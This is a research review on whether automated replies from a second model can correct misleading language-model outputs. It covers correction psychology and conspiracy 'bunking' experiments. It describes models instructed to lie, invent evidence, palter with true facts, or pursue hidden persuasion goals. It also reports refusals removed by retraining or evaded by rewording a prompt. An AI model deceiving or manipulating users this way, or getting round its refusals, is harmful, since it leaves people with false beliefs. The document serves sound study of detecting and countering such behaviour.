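# Whether automated replies can correct misleading outputs of language models

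## How corrections are tested, and what was known before chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false. One remedy is a second message that contradicts the false answer, and researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether such messages work.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her town's public swimming pool has closed. The chatbot answers that inspectors found legionella, a dangerous bacterium, in the showers. A reply appears underneath, saying that nobody found any bacteria and that the council shut the pool to save money. She has seen neither an inspection report nor the council's accounts, so she must decide which to believe from the two texts alone.

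The reply helps a reader only if it is accurate and she sees and believes it. If it is wrong and she believes it, it does harm.

### Misleading outputs and correctors

The chatbot's answer is a misleading output, meaning text from a language model that leaves a reader with a false belief. The model may have made a mistake, perhaps because bacteria are so often the cause of pool closures in news stories. Or someone, such as a campaigner who wants the pool to stay shut, may have instructed it to blame bacteria. It could even have misled her using only true sentences. It may be true that inspectors visited in March, that legionella can kill and that the pool closed in April, but she will still wrongly conclude that bacteria closed the pool. This is called paltering, and checking an answer sentence by sentence does not detect it.

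Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, told some readers that a false report had been a deliberate deception and others that it had been an honest mistake. They found no evidence that either explanation made a correction work better than simply saying that the report was false.

A corrector is anyone or anything that replies to a misleading output to correct it. It may be a second language model, which can argue at length and answer follow-up questions, a tool, such as a program that searches the web and highlights unsupported sentences, or a person. Correctors' replies also vary in detail. A bare label marks a claim as false, while a rebuttal gives reasons or evidence against it. A fact-check is a verdict on whether a claim is true, with or without an explanation.

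### Measuring a correction

Experimenters usually ask people to rate how strongly they believe a claim, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and ask again after each message. The difference between two ratings is the belief change. All the numbers in the pool example below are invented.

Suppose a group of readers initially rates its belief that "bacteria closed the pool" at 30 on average. After the chatbot's answer the average rises to 70, and after the reply it falls to 40. The reply has lowered belief by 30 points, but a quarter of the 40-point increase remains. A return to 30 would have undone the increase completely. A fall to 20 would have taken belief below the baseline, which is good if readers have learned why the pool really closed, but less good if they have just stopped believing anything about it.

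Ratings also drift without a correction, so experiments need a control group. Suppose other readers see the chatbot's answer followed by irrelevant text, and their average rating falls from 70 to 62. The reply then accounts for only 22 of the 30 points. A second control group that never sees the falsehood shows what people would have believed without it.

Experimenters also ask about true claims, to check whether people have learned from a correction or just become more distrustful in general. Discernment is how much more a person believes the true claims than the false ones.

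| Invented averages | "Bacteria closed the pool" (false) | "The council cut the pool's budget" (true) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| After the chatbot's answer | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| After a reply that informs | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| After a reply that only breeds distrust | 40 | 30 | −10 |

Both replies reduce belief in the falsehood by 30 points. But readers of the reply that makes people distrustful are no better at telling true claims from false ones than they were right after the chatbot misled them.

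Timing matters too, because people who give a rating a minute after reading a correction mostly still have the text fresh in their minds. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used a design that covers most of these points. Their participants read invented news reports, including one about a Tokyo footballer whose club had left him out of a big match. The report came in four versions, with or without a statement blaming a failed drug test, and with or without a later denial that a drug test was the reason. One version therefore gave readers the denial without the accusation. In an experiment with 604 people, some answered questions at once and others a week later. Among those who had read a false cause, the correction reduced reliance on it by d = 0.89 at once and by d = 0.39 after a week, a loss of more than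 half the benefit. Here d is the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

### Corrections of human falsehoods

Psychologists had run tests like these for decades on false claims from people and newspapers, and usually found that corrections partly work. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It found a moderate average effect, a correlation of r = .35 between receiving a correction and believing the falsehood less. Rebuttals (.38) worked better than warnings given in advance (.16). The effect was much larger for falsehoods that experimenters had made up (.48) than for those already circulating in the real world (.14) or those about politics (.15). People have no prior attachment to invented stories, so experiments that use them probably overstate how much a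 correction can change existing beliefs.

Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, combined 205 results and concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was d = 0.11, small enough for chance to explain. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attributed the null result to averaging two different measures. Some results measured how far belief fell after a correction. Others measured how much false belief remained compared with people who had never seen the falsehood, and these entered the average with a minus sign. In the pool example, if readers' belief rises from 30 to 70 and falls back to 50, the correction has removed 20 points and left 20, and the average of +20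 and −20 is zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend the choice in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a misconception, and only 28 percent of the experiments had reported both quantities. But they put the effect of correction by itself at d = 0.39 and say they never meant to suggest it was zero. They also see signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail, which would make the true figure lower. So the dispute is mostly about what counts as success. Corrections modestly reduce belief in scientific falsehoods, but much of the belief remains.

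### The continued influence effect

People who remember and accept a correction often go on reasoning from the falsehood, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The woman in the pool example might agree that there were never any bacteria and still keep her children out of the showers when the pool reopens. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which people read that somebody lit a fire on purpose, later read that this was wrong, and then answer questions about the fire as though it had been arson.

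One common explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and a bare retraction removes the cause without replacing it. People can be more comfortable with a coherent but wrong story than with a correct one that is incomplete. The main evidence, as Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Did he or didn't he?*, is that supplying another cause can make the effect disappear. On this account, "the council shut the pool to save money" should work better than "there were no bacteria". Alternative explanations also seem to help with more stubborn beliefs. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports a meta-analysis in which alternative explanations and direct fact-checking both modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs.

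The rival explanation is that people store both the falsehood and its correction in memory, but the falsehood comes to mind quickly because it is familiar, while remembering that it was wrong takes effort. If so, a correction should restate the falsehood, so that people store the two together. Wong and colleagues cite several experiments in which such reminders reduced continued influence. They also tracked the eye movements of 74 readers, who read faster when the correction came with a reminder. They take this as a sign that the new information was easier to integrate.

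Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants and found that the average influence remaining after a correction was very small (r = −.05). Mickelberg and colleagues tested whether a retracted accusation still affected people's impressions of a fictitious man, and found that it did in one of three experiments.

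The conditions under which corrections work may be more useful to know than their average effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it repeatedly, or when time had passed before the correction. They work better when the source of the falsehood corrects it. If that carries over to chatbots, a model that retracts its own claim should be more effective than a stranger who contradicts it.

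### The backfire effect

A more alarming idea, that corrections push people further into error, circulated for some years. It goes back to the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who in 2005 and 2006 gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim. Some of the articles included a correction. In two of the five experiments, the students most inclined to believe the claim believed it more after reading the correction. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

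Journalists and other researchers then treated the backfire effect as a general law. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) explains why that was a mistake. Another team found no backfire in an extensive replication. Nyhan and Reifler then joined that team to test a correction of a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare.

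Another worry is that a denial spreads the rumour it denies. Prike and colleagues built their four-version design to test this. Readers who saw only the denial did not believe the accusation more, either immediately or a week later. A third experiment, with corrections that readers had reason to doubt, gave mixed results, which is relevant when the correction comes from a machine that many readers distrust.

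### Corrections that people never meet

Even if corrections usually help and rarely backfire, many false beliefs last for years, partly because the effects of corrections wear off, though not always quickly. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and could still detect most effects more than two weeks later. Nyhan, however, reports that more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he published his full birth certificate in April 2011, but that by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level.

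The larger problem may be that people never see the correction. Nyhan cites browsing records from the weeks before the 2016 US election. Of the people who read an untrustworthy site's article that fact-checkers had examined, 3 percent also read the fact-check. Better wording would not have helped the other 97 percent. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) also found over four experiments that the format of a correction makes little difference (*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*).

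The clearest evidence concerns false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, because Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied both persuasion and exposure in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*. In January 2021 they showed a random half of a national sample a shortened Associated Press fact-check. On a four-point scale, the fact-check lowered belief in false claims by 0.20, raised belief in true ones by 0.12 and improved discernment by 0.33. These shifts were small, but they also appeared among people who approved of Trump.

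The researchers then looked at what people had read online. Around the 2020 election, only 9 percent of Biden supporters and 4 percent of Trump supporters opened at least one fact-check about fraud, and 1 percent of the participants accounted for 64 percent of all the views. Sceptical coverage was available, and more than 80 percent of the views of fraud-related articles went to articles that questioned the claims, but about half the participants saw no article on the subject. Trump supporters who did read a sceptical article were also about twice as likely as Biden supporters to come across an unsceptical one within a week. The records leave out the text of social media posts, so people may have seen more corrections than this. Even so, most corrections fail because people never see them, and an experiment that shows everyone a correction doesn't test for that. A chatbot can at least show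 a correction in the same window as the falsehood, but people may not press a verification button.

### False memories from a misleading chatbot

In most of this research, people read a falsehood in a fixed text. A conversation may do more damage. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then divided them into five groups. One group received nothing further, two read a summary of the article (one honest, one misleading), and two discussed the article with a chatbot (one honest, one misleading). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that each group had 36 people and that the articles dealt with Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, mixed false points in with true ones. Participants then said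 whether each of 15 points had been in the article. Five of the points were misinformation.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest real ones. They were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest conditions. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that it increased false memories, but by Hedrih's account the increase was too small to rule out chance. The groups were small, and because the memory test came straight afterwards, the experiment doesn't show how long the false memories last. The MIT Media Lab describes a related experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. Those interviewed by a chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and the number had not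 fallen a week later.

In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, no one told participants before the memory test that the chatbot had misled them, so the results show the damage but not how much of it a reply could repair. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, a model first argued people into a belief, and researchers then tested whether a correction could reverse it.

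## A second model rebuts the first: the conspiracy experiments

Four experiments with 3,996 Americans come closest to directly testing whether one model can undo the damage another has done. In each, participants discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). After bunking, a second model tried to correct what the first had told participants.

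### How the experiments worked

The experimenters asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory that he or she felt unsure about, and used a model to screen out descriptions from people who plainly believed or rejected the theory. Participants then rated how likely the theory was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100, and the experimenters kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. This left room for ratings to rise or fall, but it excluded committed believers, who are probably harder to correct.

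Each participant then chatted with a bunking or a debunking model, chosen at random. Participants could leave after sending two messages, and the chat ended after they had sent ten. They then gave a second rating.

The studies differed mainly in the model and its instructions. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. The experimenters told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o with nearly the same instructions. Study 3 added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Study 4 extended the work to newer models, including GPT-5.2.

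Everyone who had talked to a bunking model in the first three studies then received a two-part correction. They first read an on-screen notice that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions to show that they had understood it. They then started a new chat with a second instance of the model, which had different instructions and could read the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions. It was instructed to identify the specific false claims and rebut all of them with facts in its opening message. Participants could argue back for up to ten messages or leave after one. They then gave a third rating.

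In Study 1, the same retrained model misled people and then, once its instructions changed, wrote the rebuttal of its own false claims.

### What happened to belief

One participant began almost exactly undecided about chemtrails, the chemicals that governments supposedly spray in secret from aircraft, with a belief rating of 49. The rating rose to 99 after the participant talked to the bunking model and fell to 10 after the correction. The average ratings moved in the same directions, but much less.

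| | Change after bunking | Change after correction | Final rating compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (average) | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 |
| Study 2 (average) | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 |
| Chemtrails participant | +50 | −89 | −39 |

(The averages are separate estimates, so they don't add up exactly.)

On average, then, the correction removed the whole increase and a little more. Psychologists usually get much weaker results when they correct human falsehoods, and some of the false belief tends to remain. But the conditions here were unusually good, because the falsehoods were only minutes old, the participants had never been firmly attached to the theory, and the corrector knew exactly what each of them had heard.

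Another sensible comparison is with people who talked only to a debunking model, who ended about 11 points below their first rating. People who went through bunking and then correction ended only 5.8 or 3.2 points below theirs, so they finished roughly 5 to 8 points more favourable to the theory. This gap may be a lasting effect of the bunking, much like the continued influence effect. It may also have arisen because the corrector concentrated on the first model's claims and people could leave after a single message.

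Every bunked participant in these studies received the correction, so no group shows how far ratings would have fallen without one. The experimenters had an ethical reason for this, as they did not want people to leave believing a model's false claims. Some of the fall could be ordinary drift. Drift seems unlikely to explain a fall of 19 points within a few minutes, but the exact size of the correction's effect is uncertain.

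Bunking also slightly raised people's belief in conspiracies in general, and it increased their trust in AI more than debunking did. Participants found the bunking model more informative and more collaborative than the debunking model. In the first three studies, the third rating covered only the theory participants had discussed, so it is unclear whether the correction undid any of these other effects.

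### Whether people just follow the last speaker

People may simply agree with whichever model they talked to last. The first model raises their belief, the second lowers it, and a third could presumably raise it again.

Study 4 gives a partial answer. Some of its corrections followed debunking, and the effect of the debunking persisted. If corrections worked only by discrediting the previous speaker, these participants should have moved back towards the conspiracy theory, because that speaker had argued against it. The result is also some evidence that the corrections did more than breed distrust, which ratings of a single false theory cannot show.

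But a weaker version of the objection still holds. A corrector that sticks to the facts would not defend chemtrails after a model had argued against them, so the last message in both groups presumably agreed with the evidence. People who believe whichever message comes last would therefore have ended up sceptical in either group. A proper test would reverse the order, with an honest model first and then a "corrector" instructed to lie.

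Studies 1 and 2 give reason to worry about how that test would turn out. The bunking model moved undecided people about as far as the debunking model did, and they liked it better. Someone who wanted to protect a falsehood could set up a model to "correct" accurate answers, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model would fail.

### How much the notice could do without the rebuttal

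The notice and the rebuttal always arrived together, so their effects can't be separated using the ratings after the correction. This matters in practice because a chatbot company that discovered a manipulated model could send all of that model's users a notice within a day, whereas rebutting each conversation takes more work and can introduce new mistakes.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices given before a conversation. They had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third of the participants saw no notice, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Another third saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI, and their support rose by 13.1 points, so the label made no real difference. Nearly everyone realised the chatbot was an AI anyway, including 98 to 99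 percent of those who saw no label.

The last third of participants saw the same label with a fuller warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. A banner repeated the main point throughout the chat. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants didn't leave the conversation early. They reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the others did, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

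If a notice given after bunking had worked equally well, it would have removed about 7 of the 13.6 points in Study 1. The full correction removed 19.2 points, so the rebuttal would still account for about 12 of them.

The assumption is probably generous, because people warned beforehand can argue with each message as they read it, while people warned afterwards have to think back over a conversation that has already persuaded them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a late warning in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot, and in some groups the chatbot had secret instructions to push sponsored titles. Afterwards they could keep the book or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and let people choose again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion,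 the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

A reader may still want a book after learning that somebody paid to promote it, so this is weaker evidence than a change in a factual belief would be. The same caution applies to another result from the experiment. Warning shoppers in advance and marking the promoted books "Sponsored" reduced the share who chose one from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a much larger effect from a warning that named the chatbot's exact goal and quoted its orders. The wording may matter, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

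Research on debriefing comes closer to the conspiracy experiments. When researchers deceive people in a study, they debrief them at the end by explaining the deception. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard debriefings work. In one test, false claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless text. Hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

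Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger debriefing, with a detailed fact-check and a box that participants had to tick to affirm they had seen false information. In two experiments, it improved belief accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. The conspiracy experiments similarly combined specific facts with a check that people had understood.

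Average belief also ended below its starting point in both studies, which is a simpler reason to think that the rebuttal mattered. Participants who learned that the first model was lying, and therefore ignored everything it said, should have returned to their original ratings and had no obvious reason to go lower. They seem to have learned something from the second conversation.

They may instead have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. The experimenters had just told them that the first model's statements were false and quizzed them on it. Clayton and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own method and call for research on whether the people who tick the box sincerely change their minds. In ordinary life, a correction rarely comes with this authority, and the person who receives it may not know whether to trust the first model, the second or neither.

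### Whether the correction lasts

Participants gave all three ratings in a single sitting. Study 1 took 26 minutes on average, and Studies 2 and 3 took 22. The experimenters did not measure belief again days or weeks later, so the results show only that a correction works immediately.

The effects of a persuasive conversation with a model can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on political opinions, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The bunking and the correction were both conversations with a model, so some of the effect of each would presumably also last a month.

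If both effects shrank to 40 percent after a month, the bunking would still add about 5.4 points to the average Study 1 participant's belief and the correction would subtract about 7.7, leaving the participant slightly more sceptical than at the start. Belief would end up above its starting point only if the correction faded considerably faster than the falsehood. That could happen, since corrections in the experiment by Prike and colleagues with invented news reports had lost more than half their benefit after a week.

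*Debriefing works* reports a more encouraging result from people who had read fake news stories in an experiment and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, fewer of them had false memories, and they believed the stories less. They found the debunked stories less believable than new fake ones. People no longer believed most of the false memories that remained. But reading a fake story is milder than arguing with a model for ten messages, and only a delayed rating in a bunking experiment would show whether debriefing has a lasting effect there too.

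### Misleading people with true statements

The experimenters told the corrector to find and correct false claims. This works best when the first model has made many false claims, and it had made fewer than one might expect. The experimenters used one model to split the conversations into separate factual claims and another, connected to a search engine, to score each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). Even in Study 1, where the model was allowed to invent evidence, only about a fifth of the bunking claims scored below 40, compared with about a tenth of the debunking claims.

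In Study 3, the bunking and debunking models were told to be truthful and were almost equally accurate, with average scores of 90 and 91. Bunking still raised belief by 4.8 points. The bunking model was paltering, which here meant picking out suggestive facts, dropping the context and putting true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

In the chemtrails case, a model could truthfully write that some aircraft trails last for hours while others vanish, that governments have paid for cloud seeding, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will approve them all, but the reader will come away thinking that secret spraying is quite plausible. A useful rebuttal has to add missing context, such as the fact that trails last longer in cold, humid air, and explain why the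 three facts together do not show that there is a conspiracy.

In Study 3, belief in the conspiracy theory also fell considerably after a second model corrected the first. But the second model could see the first model's instructions and knew that the conversation had been an attempt to promote a conspiracy theory. A fact-checker who finds the same text online has to work this out from the text alone.

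One response is to judge answers as a whole. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses a model to check another model's replies for paltering, which the paper defines as technically true statements that intentionally leave out key context. The judge has to identify what a reply omitted, which is harder than checking the claims it contains. It also has to guess whether the omission was intentional, since a short, honest answer leaves out context too.

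Another response is to expose the attempt to influence people instead of correcting the facts. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that does this during the conversation. It tags messages that use tactics such as flattery or appeals to authority, highlights the wording and explains what hidden aim the tactic might serve. In their experiment, 488 people asked a model with a harmful hidden objective for advice. Those who saw the tags moved 78 percent less towards the model's objective than those who did not.

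The effect is large for a tool that doesn't rebut any claims. It also suggests that timing matters, since a warning mid-conversation can affect how people read the next message. But whether people look at such a tool can depend on small details. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version, testers had noticed the tags under the messages but rarely used a side panel with the full details.

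The tool targets emotional manipulation, so a model that lists dry but selective facts might trigger few of its tags. And because everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, the results don't show whether tags would also put people off honest advice. The intent warning tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr has the same weakness. Telling people to be on their guard reduces the influence of good arguments along with bad ones. A rebuttal that supplies the missing facts at least gives people a way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

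### What people pass on

The experimenters also had participants write mock social media posts to see what they would tell others. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect on them.

So a model may be able to make people privately more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory without leading them to promote it. Perhaps people are embarrassed to promote a theory they only half believe, but are comfortable posting reasons to doubt one. If the pattern holds on real platforms, people would share claims from misleading conversations less than claims from accurate ones. However, the mock posts had no audience, and the participants had started out undecided. People who already share conspiracy theories might behave differently.

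### Preventing the damage instead

The truth instruction in Study 3, a form of prevention, reduced the effect of bunking from 11.9 points with the ordinary GPT-4o to 4.8. It left debunking as effective as before, at about 11 points. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of bunking conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory but did not really do so in its opening reply. Participants in these conversations came to believe the theory less, by 14.4 points. Some of the conversations began with a case for the conspiracy and turned into a case against it once the model started listing accurate facts. But even when the model argued for the theory as instructed, the truth instruction cut the effect of bunking by about two thirds compared with Study 2.

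The results also depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's standard safety training did not stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

Whether correction works better than the truth instruction depends on how many misled people see the correction. Every participant in Study 2 saw it, and they ended 3.2 points below where they had started, while those who talked to the truthful bunking model ended 4.8 points above. Outside the laboratory, many people would miss the correction and keep the full 11.9-point increase. On the Study 2 figures, a correction would have to reach about 47 percent of misled people to bring the average increase down to 4.8 points. In the browsing records that Nyhan cites, only 3 percent of people who read untrustworthy articles also saw the fact-check. At that rate, the average increase would still be about 11.4 points.

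A chatbot company could reach far more people by putting the correction in the same chat window. But a company that can do this could usually also instruct the model to be truthful, and so prevent the falsehood. Corrections from a second model are therefore most valuable when someone else controls the first one.

Prevention is weakest in that situation. A campaigner who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will not tell the model to be truthful. Refusals that a developer has trained into the model are harder to get around, but retraining can remove them, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. Sometimes a slight change in wording is enough to avoid a refusal. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, refused to argue for one tax policy in 5 of 10 test runs. After they softened the wording slightly, it argued for the policy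 in all 10. A model might reasonably be more flexible about a tax policy than about a conspiracy theory, however.

An instruction to be truthful helps when a model can already identify a claim as false. GPT-4o evidently often could, since it dropped many of its false claims when told to be truthful. The instruction does much less for honest mistakes. Somebody has to notice those, and a second model can do so only if it has better information than the first. The corrector in these experiments started with the information that the first model had been told to mislead.

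## What a model's rebuttal needs in order to work

The corrector in the bunking experiments talked to people who started out undecided, and it could read the first model's instructions. In older experiments, the model had neither advantage. The participants already believed a conspiracy theory, often firmly, and the model had access only to what they had told it. The researchers later removed parts of the rebuttal one at a time, which gives some idea of which parts an automatic correction can do without.

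### The DebunkBot experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) published the first of these experiments in *Science* as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed each description into a statement, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. DebunkBot, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then tried to talk the participant out of the theory. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rated their statement again.

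DebunkBot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, an essay for general readers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand add that the conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and that about a quarter of the participants no longer believed the theory. In one example, the model responded to a common argument against the official account of the 9/11 attacks, that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. The model agreed, but replied that the fuel burns hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength, which is enough to bring down a tower. A rebuttal to paltering likewise needs to accept the true statement and supply the fact it leaves out.

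The researchers contacted participants from the first of their two experiments again after ten days and after two months. At two months, the participants' doubts were about as strong as they had been right after the conversation. The effect lasted far better than that of the corrections in the experiment by Prike and colleagues, which is a reason to hope that one model's correction of another would last too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on some theories that have circulated for centuries.

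According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false. But people have investigated theories about the Moon landing or the Kennedy assassination for decades, so the model had plenty of good material to draw on.

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put spliced rows into the public dataset. They have since posted corrected data with 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20 percent. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students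 had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Those replications and the original team's later work leave little reason to doubt the basic effect.

### Removing one part at a time

DebunkBot may have worked because people deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, relaxed because it was polite, or gave up under the volume of text. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations with 2,193 believers. Each version of the conversation changed one feature of the original. Study 1 used GPT-4 and Study 2 used GPT-5.2.

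| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: standard conversation | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Aim disclosed | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | The instructions presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Inform only | The model had orders to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Half the length | About 590 words from the model instead of about 1,230 | 13.8 |
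| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Study 2: standard conversation | Nothing | 14.6 |
| One message | A single tailored message replaced the conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | The conversation was about cats and dogs, for example | 1.4 |

Participants' belief started at about 80 points, so the standard conversation reduced it by roughly 14 percent in Study 1 and 18 percent in Study 2. Only the version without facts did clearly worse. It reduced belief by 3.8 points, about a third of the standard effect, and some of that may be ordinary drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked about something else.

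We can conclude little from the small differences between the other versions, because Study 1 could reliably detect only a loss of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the model's aim may well reduce the effect by a point or two, but an honest corrector can probably disclose its aim and still be effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a far more damaging warning, but it also disclosed that their chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose.

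Two further versions changed how the researchers measured belief. In one, participants rated a statement that left out the evidence they had cited. Belief fell just as much, so participants became less confident in the theory itself, not just in one of their reasons for it.

Without facts, the model still replied that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message included an appeal to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A typical specific claim was that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge, which explains why it stood out straight on the Moon.

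This version removed facts, sources and reasoning all at once, so it can't show which of them matters most. It also replaced them with appeals to feeling, which people may have found irritating. Costello and colleagues therefore compared what the model wrote in different conversations. Belief fell more when its first message relied heavily on evidence or cited sources and experts. Friendliness and storytelling made no measurable difference. This is only a correlation, and a model may have better evidence against some theories than others. The inform-only version is better evidence that a corrector doesn't need warmth, because it was much less warm than the standard version and did no worse.

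Research on other ways of correcting conspiracy theories has produced similar findings. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, combined 273 results from 56 samples. According to Dolan's PsyPost article, examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Effects were also larger when the arguments addressed the belief the researchers later measured.

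### One message and no conversation

A system that automatically corrects misleading outputs may be able to send only one message, and the reader may never reply. In Study 2, a single message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation, though the true figure could be between 58 and 100 percent.

People who got a single message were also less likely to quit. Less than 1 percent of them left before the second rating, compared with about 5 percent of those who started the conversation. When the researchers counted everyone who quit as unmoved, the conversation lowered belief by 12.5 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points more. Outside an experiment, where nobody is paid to stay, the difference between the conversation and the single message could disappear.

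However, nobody tested a single short message, which is probably what an automatic reply would have to be. Even the half-length conversations contained almost 600 words from the model, which is a lot to read under a chatbot's answer.

The model also had each participant's belief and their reasons for it before it wrote anything. A corrector that replies to a misleading output has only the output and the user's messages. That may be enough when the output created the belief. In the pool example, the woman believes the claim about bacteria because the chatbot told her about an inspection, so the reason the corrector has to address is in the output. But if she had already heard about the bacteria from a neighbour who works at the pool, and the chatbot merely agreed with her, the corrector might rebut the chatbot's reasons without addressing hers.

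All the versions in *Just the Facts* were tailored to the participant, so they can't show how much less effective a general-purpose reply would be. Experiments on very recent events come closest to testing this, by comparing a tailored conversation with a fact sheet.

### Events only a few days old

If a rebuttal depends on evidence, it should work badly when hardly any exists. David Rand, one of the researchers, makes this point in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. A model is good at pulling together the large amount of debunking material about classic conspiracy theories, but it has no similar supply for a shooting that happened last week.

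*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 1,514 American adults who suspected a conspiracy. The first took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

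The models, two versions of Google's Gemini, had finished training before the events, so the researchers compiled a fact base from news reports and put it in the models' instructions. It separated confirmed facts, rumours that investigators or journalists had already disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web to check facts.

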